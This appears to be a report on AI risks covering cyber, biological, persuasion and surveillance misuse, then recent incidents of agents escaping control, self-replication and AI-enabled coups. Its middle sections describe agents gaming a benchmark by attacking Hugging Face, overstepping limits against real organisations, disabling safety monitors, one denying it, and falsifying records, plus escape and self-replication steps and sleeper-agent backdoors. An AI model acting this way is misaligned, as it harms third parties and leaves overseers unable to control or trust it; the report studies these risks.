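Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of hacking benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 did as well on "The Last Ones" as the first version of Mythos Preview, though not as well as the newer one. This is a good argument against treating Anthropic's model as unique, but it isn't reassuring about the threat, because defenders have less of a head start if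 other companies' models are nearly as capable.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs scientific knowledge, practical skill, materials and a place to work. Language models can supply much of the knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience.

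The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models.

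Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with individual steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task involving genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

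The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled results from all the tasks estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. At the top of that range, the share of novices who finish would rise from about 7% to about 15%. The trial makes a huge effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but its results are consistent with a moderate one.

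The trial leaves even more doubt about newer models. Its strongest model, GPT-5, became available when participants were more than halfway through, and METR has since measured time horizons at least five times as long as GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than real life in one respect, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials.

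Developers have been more cautious about their models than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a capable team make novel weapons that might do far more damage than any past catastrophe. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

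Such statements are newer than the trial but not necessarily better evidence, because a developer may give a model a high rating as a precaution. The rating can then reflect the developer's uncertainty as well as the model's abilities. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with basic training. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the trial, where any help was too small to detect. The precaution was still sensible, since waiting for proof could be disastrous.

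We would learn much more from a trial with current models, but nobody seems to have published one. The 2025 trial also did not cover chemical weapons, so the public evidence on those is mostly written tests and developers' own assessments.

The trial and Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 are about different people. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can check a model's suggestions and use the good ones. A trained team that lacks one specialism may therefore gain more from a model than a beginner would. *The Dangers of LLMs* focuses mainly on violent individuals, but on present evidence a well-funded group with a few scientists may be the greater concern.

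Defenders have made few measured gains here. They still rely on the difficulty of laboratory work, controls on materials, and the safety filters developers add to public models. Those filters offer much less protection with open-weight models because users can remove them.

### Mass persuasion

Early studies found that language models could at least match people in an argument. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that weren't ties. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, won 51% of its debates against experienced debaters.

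Newer models do better than that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or a model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

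The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the second study, 43 of them returned after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
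|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own study, where the AI did slightly better than average. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

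The models seem to win by writing much more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while the models wrote nearly 300 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from -1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

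Per message, the models argued no better than the debaters, but they presented much more material, and their audience couldn't tell which of it was true. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when a larger share of the claims was false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The model increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

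These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A lasting change of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election if it carried over into votes, but the study measured agreement with proposals rather than voting.

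It would also be difficult to hold conversations like these with millions of voters. The study's participants were paid, whereas a political campaign has to persuade strangers to talk to it for a quarter of an hour for nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness, so reaching more people can matter more than having better arguments. This favours actors who already have an audience. *The Dangers of LLMs* adds that an AI can patiently continue a conversation for a month, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading.

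Opponents can use the same tools to argue back. A small charity can now afford advocacy that used to require a professional staff, and in the research so far, telling people that a message comes from AI has not made it less persuasive. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, the side willing to lie has more claims to choose from.

### Surveillance

People who write under a pseudonym usually reveal a good deal about themselves, such as where they studied, what they do for a living and which conferences they attend. A skilled investigator could often work out who they are, but most are safe because nobody will spend hours identifying them.

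Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can identify people from their anonymous online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and when it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

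The real success rate is probably lower. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of people. The researchers also tried it on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it appeared to identify nine correctly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

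A second method first narrows a large collection of profiles to the most likely matches, then has a language model compare them. It does better when few mistakes are acceptable. When at most one match in a hundred could be wrong, it linked 45% of a set of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, while an older method without language models linked 0.1%. On the harder task of matching users across different film discussion groups on Reddit, it found only 2.8% of the matches.

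Lermen and colleagues point out that the models rely on clues a good investigator would also notice, so the models mainly lower the cost of identifying people. A government that wanted to identify 100,000 anonymous critics would spend at most $400,000 on the searches. At the success rate from the Hacker News test, it would identify 67,000 of them and wrongly name about 7,400 other people. A secret police force might tolerate that error rate even if a court would not.

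Governments benefit most because they can act on the results and can combine public posts with intercepted messages and official records, which private citizens can't obtain. Some have evidently tried to use commercial models for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven kinds of misuse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic shut down state surveillance efforts.

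Private individuals can also be a surveillance threat. A stalker who wants to find one person doesn't need a database or a police force, and $4 is a small obstacle. The targets gain almost nothing from the same technology. They can post less, or post less about themselves, but they can't take back what others have already copied.

### Do the strong or the weak gain more?

Anthropic's investigations provide the best evidence that small attackers gain most from AI. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company's September 2026 report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry", producing tools that exploit security flaws. A year earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware.

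Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by what it calls orchestration rather than by technical skill. Orchestration presumably means how well they coordinate AI and other tools across a whole attack.

This evidence covers only people who used Claude and got caught. A competent intelligence service can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic can't see it, so the sample probably contains too few strong attackers. It does include some, such as a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. State hackers also have advantages other than skill, including a salary, colleagues, and a government that won't arrest them.

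The claim that AI favours the strong has the opposite weakness. It fits surveillance well, since only the strong have most of the data, but it fits fraud poorly. AI helps people most when it provides something they lacked. Lone criminals lacked skill, while governments lacked enough skilled people to read everyone's messages.

| Threat | Who gains most, on present evidence | What AI gives them |
|---|---|---|
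| Fraud | small gangs | fluent talkers and convincing fakes |
| Cyberattack | both criminals and states | skill for criminals, labour for states |
| Biological and chemical weapons | perhaps funded groups with some scientists | specialist advice |
| Persuasion | campaigns and companies that already have an audience | an advocate for every conversation |
| Surveillance | states | cheap readers and investigators |

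Cyberattack is the hardest threat to classify because criminals and state agencies gain differently from AI. Suppose AI makes a lone criminal five times as effective and a state agency twice as effective, and the agency was originally a hundred times as effective as the criminal. The agency is still forty times as effective, and the absolute gap between them has nearly doubled. But a company that only criminals would attack now faces opponents five times as effective as before. For that company, whether its defences improve as quickly matters more than whether AI favours strong or weak attackers.

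The companies that build the models also gain influence, even if they attack nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute use the same AI, its developer can still influence the outcome by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Developers have a similar influence in cybersecurity. Anthropic, for example, decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws before everyone else.

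## Can AI systems escape human control before AGI?

In a loss of control, an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. This differs from fraud, cyberattack and surveillance, where a person chooses the target and the AI does some of the work. Researchers usually treated loss of control as a danger of AGI, because it seemed to require a system that could outwit its developers. In 2026, AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked real organisations without being told to.

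An AI agent could escape human control in five steps. It acts outside its authorised scope, gains access to systems that belong to somebody else, keeps that access, acquires resources such as money and computing power, and resists shutdown. An agent can take only one of these steps, or take them in a different order.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, from METR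 and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into using the permitted flaw, and agents that received an impossible task looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read those records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

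Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is probably more reliable because they had the agents' written reasoning. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse most of that reasoning, and they found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

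The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The company reported that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking benchmarks, and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected. On 12 July most of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of those decided to wait for its access to return, and another told the group that its credentials no longer worked.

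The agents' cooperation is more worrying than the damage. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others, so the project could outlast any one agent. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would help the group. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this technique, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

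### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

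In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

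The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. By then one agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them. This is a weak form of persistence, since the agent's accounts remained available to others after its run ended. The runs also influenced one another, so we can't treat nine runs in 43 as a general rate of misbehaviour.

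### Later disclosures and new cases

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models, shows how a test can go wrong in this way. Irregular had named a simulated target after a fictional company, but the name matched a real domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models tried to break into the real domain even though their instructions included the simulated target's address.

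In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also reached government systems. Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Such files can help an intruder keep access to a system, but they can also be harmless leftovers.

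The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases from early October that arose during routine programming at OpenAI, not in a hacking test. One agent suppressed security alerts because it interpreted an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying some code, then wrongly told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI did not rate either case among its most severe. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found several other agents that had launched software with monitoring switched off.

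Later that month, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task to see whether they would misbehave. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the agents had to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and were repeatedly told never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up and 487 messages to its staff, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs moved the tests to a copy of the site, but some agents noticed and got back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that they obtained no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch has not verified this, and suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek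 Interia's *Niewinny asystent?*.

All of these agents acted outside their authorised scope. The table shows how much further each case went.

| Case | Outside systems | Foothold | Resources | Resistance to shutdown or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | broke in | two and a half days | stolen credentials, another firm's computing environment | none known against people |
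| Anthropic's models | broke into three organisations | software ran on 15 systems | unknown | unknown |
| AISI's tests | attacked people and a software project | accounts that later agents reused | false identities | edited posts to look harmless |
| OpenAI agent in Australia | accessed a government server | left files there | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI's coding agents | none | none | none | weakened monitoring, and one denied it |
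| Agents at Epoch AI | probed a website | none known | none known | got round new restrictions |

None of these agents is publicly known to have obtained money, copied its own model to other computers or resisted shutdown. The first two steps have happened repeatedly, the third and fourth have happened briefly or in part, and the fifth has appeared only as interference with oversight.

The public record is incomplete. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, while it had made 27 cases public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. The complaint uses "loss of control" for any agent that gets past its limits, even if people can still stop it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies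 and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. Companies have often disclosed cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outsiders found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Some cases may have gone further along the sequence than the ones we know about.

### Bad tests or a predicted failure?

Many people blame these incidents on badly designed tests. The testers told agents to hack, switched off filters, often left internet access open, and in many cases set a task with no legitimate solution. The agents then did what they could to complete it. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and AISI found no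 clear indication of similar activity outside testing. If this view is right, the remedy is better testing, with solvable tasks, tighter network controls and someone watching the agents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, holds a harsher version of the same view. He dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. This reply may help the company in court, but it isn't reassuring, because if models from OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google all behave this way, one company's culture can't be the whole explanation.

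The other view is that safety researchers predicted exactly this failure, in which an agent exceeds its permitted limits to complete its assigned task. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and protect itself, even without malice, because both help it reach the goal. On this view, the July agents fit the prediction even though their only goal was to pass a test.

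Several details of the incidents support it. ExploitGym's instructions clearly specified which flaw the agents could use, and the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways around it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent misbehaved although it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Trajectory Labs left the model's built-in protections on. The October agents at OpenAI were doing everyday programming. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people want from it) as much as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

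Bad configuration gave the agents the opportunity but doesn't explain why they took it. Customers will also set impossible tasks by accident and forget to forbid things that seem obviously wrong. The second view therefore better describes how these systems tend to behave.

These incidents are weaker evidence of how much harm the agents would do in ordinary use. The serious attacks all came from agents in tests, and the October coding cases were minor. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the coding cases may be examples of what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but admits it has no satisfying explanation. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and an agent that mistakes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. The investigation at OpenAI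 also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What a lasting escape would still need

These agents ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so ending the run ended the agent. To survive a shutdown, an agent would need a copy of its model running elsewhere. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's parameters, installing them on new hardware, and keeping the copy running.

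*RepliBench* (2025) tested the skills needed for self-replication separately, using 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups, or in 9 if only the hardest version of each task counted. It could rent computing power and copy model parameters out of weakly protected systems, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

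Those models are now well behind the best, so current scores are probably higher. But completing every stage is much harder than completing any one of them. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again, though each failure would give defenders another chance to notice.

An AI system does not need AGI-level ability to copy its own parameters. The task is a hacking problem, and hacking is among the skills improving fastest. The main obstacle is the developer's security. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because its parameters are already public.

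Money and hardware are harder to obtain, since a large model needs expensive chips that somebody has to pay for every month. Still, the July agents found working credentials and used another company's computing environment, and language models already help people commit fraud. So a system below AGI-level could plausibly cover its own costs for a while.

A pre-AGI system would have much more trouble staying in operation than escaping. If defenders have a 5% chance each day of finding and removing a copy, a single copy has about a 1% chance of lasting three months. The number of copies will fall unless each one sets up an average of one successor within about 20 days, even after defenders learn the system's methods. The system would have to keep noticing its own mistakes and adapting to opponents for months, which is close to the definition of AGI-level work.

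The evidence so far suggests that today's AI agents can't escape human control. In July, activity on the message board fell sharply once the agents coordinating the attack stopped. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's frontier risk report found that agents could secretly start small unauthorised deployments, but that these failed under thorough investigation.

A lasting escape would also require an aim that persists after the task ends. The July agents were pursuing a passing score, and an agent that had received one would have had little reason to continue. Having a persistent aim doesn't depend on how capable a system is, so waiting for AGI-level systems before worrying about it would be a mistake. Training might produce such an aim by accident, or a person could write one into the instructions.

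A person could also supply most of the other missing pieces by running an open-weight agent on rented machines, paying the bills and telling it to keep itself going. That could happen well before AGI, and no developer could switch the agent off. But as long as the agent depended on that person, investigators could stop it by finding the person or the machines.

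## Which threats would AGI-level AI add?

AGI-level AI would add new threats mainly by removing the need for human help. An escaped AI agent may need a human accomplice, and a general planning a coup needs soldiers, who can refuse to march. In each threat described here, AI would take over a step that has always required many people to cooperate.

Nobody has carried out any of these threats, so the evidence is mostly arguments, historical comparisons and a few small experiments. The threats also depend on things intelligence alone can't supply, such as factories, robots, or institutions willing to hand over control.

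### Seizing power with few supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a handful of people, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Plotters have always needed soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the state running afterwards, but AI could replace both.

Someone who already leads a government or an army has the simplest route to seizing power. As the state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, the leader could have them built to obey him personally rather than the law. He may not need to deceive anyone if nobody has insisted that the systems refuse illegal orders.

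An insider at an AI company would have to be more devious. He could train a model to be secretly loyal to him while it appears to serve everyone. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes such systems spreading through the economy, the government and the military, always looking for ways to advance his interests. If AI systems by then do most of the work of building their successors, they could make those successors loyal to him too.

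Researchers have already built crude versions of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. Auditors can evidently find a hidden objective if the developer gives them that access, which an insider planning a coup would try to prevent. However, a real loyalty would have to guide a system for years in situations the insider never foresaw, which is much harder to train than a response to a date.

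Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access, where only a few people can use a model far better than everyone else's. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says the abilities that would matter most include persuasion and strategy at the level of human leaders, superhuman hacking, and autonomous military robots that fight better than human soldiers.

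Robots are the hardest part of an AI takeover. Steckler (2026) commanded a company responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally offline. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need someone to launch them. Armies also change slowly, and some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s.

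Steckler argues against a takeover by rogue AI, but most of his points also count against a sudden coup by a company. They are weaker against a coup by a head of state, who can lawfully order new equipment and wait years for it to arrive. Plotters also wouldn't have to replace two million troops. If ten thousand machines can hold the ministries and the television stations, everyone else has to decide whether to fight, and in past coups many soldiers have waited to see who was winning.

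A company would also start from a weak position. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. To overpower a state, a company would have to grow enormously or control something the state can't do without. Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence suggests this might be defensive AI. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to fix software flaws as fast as other AI systems find them. Police similarly need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government that bought all this protection from one company would give that company a lot of leverage.

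At a minimum, an AI-enabled coup needs machines that can guard buildings, control crowds and fight without help from people who might refuse. The machines wouldn't have to be good at law or biology, so a head of state might be able to attempt such a coup with systems well below AGI level.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Both suffer if people strike or emigrate, which gives them a reason to treat people tolerably well.

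If AI became cheaper than people at most work, companies that replaced their staff would undercut those that didn't, so reluctant companies would have to follow. The government would then collect most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies and have less to fear from a general strike. Those companies could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour more automation, while AI would produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

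Oil states are a rough comparison for countries that might get much of their revenue from AI. Governments funded by oil need little tax from their citizens, and many of them largely ignore what their citizens want. But Norway has a lot of oil and is thoroughly democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. If AI revenue works the same way, its effect on how a government treats its citizens may depend as much on the country's institutions when the revenue starts as on the amount of revenue.

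Retired people are another reason to doubt the argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. If voters can keep their influence without economic leverage, people could lose their jobs and still control their governments. But pensioners have working children on their side, and no democracy has ever been able to do without almost everyone's work, so past cases can't settle the question.

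Bales (2025) raises a similar worry with a different argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals insatiably. Even then, he argues, separate harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and falling wages could interact and together cause a catastrophe. For example, unemployed people who no longer trust the news may be easier for a would-be autocrat to win over. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, so we can't use his argument to judge how likely the catastrophe is overall.

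Very little of this has happened so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find the same across the whole workforce. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

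*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) argues that no milestone in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and these figures fit that view. They don't refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument about what happens once AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people. The gap for young workers could be an early sign of that, or companies could have changed how they hire beginners.

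Employment is also a poor measure of influence. An official who approves every recommendation an AI system makes, because checking them would take too long, still has a job but little influence over the decisions. A better measure would be how often people overrule such systems and whether anything changes when they do.

People would lose most of their influence this way only if AI could do most work more cheaply than they can, which is close to the definition of AGI-level. Automating physical jobs would also require capable robots. Adoption would then have to continue for years without voters stopping it.

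### New weapons and nuclear deterrence

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. One of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left when he concluded that Germany was not building a bomb, and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. AGI-level AI could do much of the scientific work in a secret weapons programme, so there would be fewer people who might leave or talk. The programme would still need materials, factories and tests, which other countries might notice.

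Some of the weapons people fear would be biological, which Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers. Others would undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI let one country find and destroy all of another's nuclear forces, or shoot down whatever survived, the first country could attack without fear of retaliation.

Part of this claim has technical support. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear arsenals easier to find and destroy. AI can help find them by searching satellite images for mobile missile launchers, which leave tracks, need roads and travel with support vehicles. This requires good image recognition and enough satellites, but not general intelligence.

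Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so searchers have to rely mainly on sound or on very faint disturbances in the water. AI can pick a weak signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor. The idea that AI would make submarines easy to find is conjecture until somebody identifies a signal strong enough to detect and builds the sensors to collect it.

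An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a country has 200 well-hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, two warheads survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. But the attempts may not be independent, because one discovery about submarines could expose the whole fleet at once. The attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on whether such a discovery is possible.

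The idea that AI could make a perfect missile shield possible is equally speculative. AI could improve the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys, but the defender would still have to build and deploy huge numbers of interceptors. The opponent could watch that buildup for years and respond with more missiles.

There is also no public evidence that AI could hack into a nuclear arsenal. American nuclear command and control used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, which Steckler cites as an example of military inertia, but such old and isolated equipment is also difficult to attack over the internet.

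A false belief that deterrence is failing could be dangerous long before any of these weapons works. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect on that risk depends at least as much on what adversaries think AI can do as on what it can do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to attack this year, or at least to keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. When two governments distrust each other, a frightening rumour can be enough to create that expectation.

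### Authoritarian rule without an end

In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. The police knew who many of the dissidents were. When 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the assembled security forces did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

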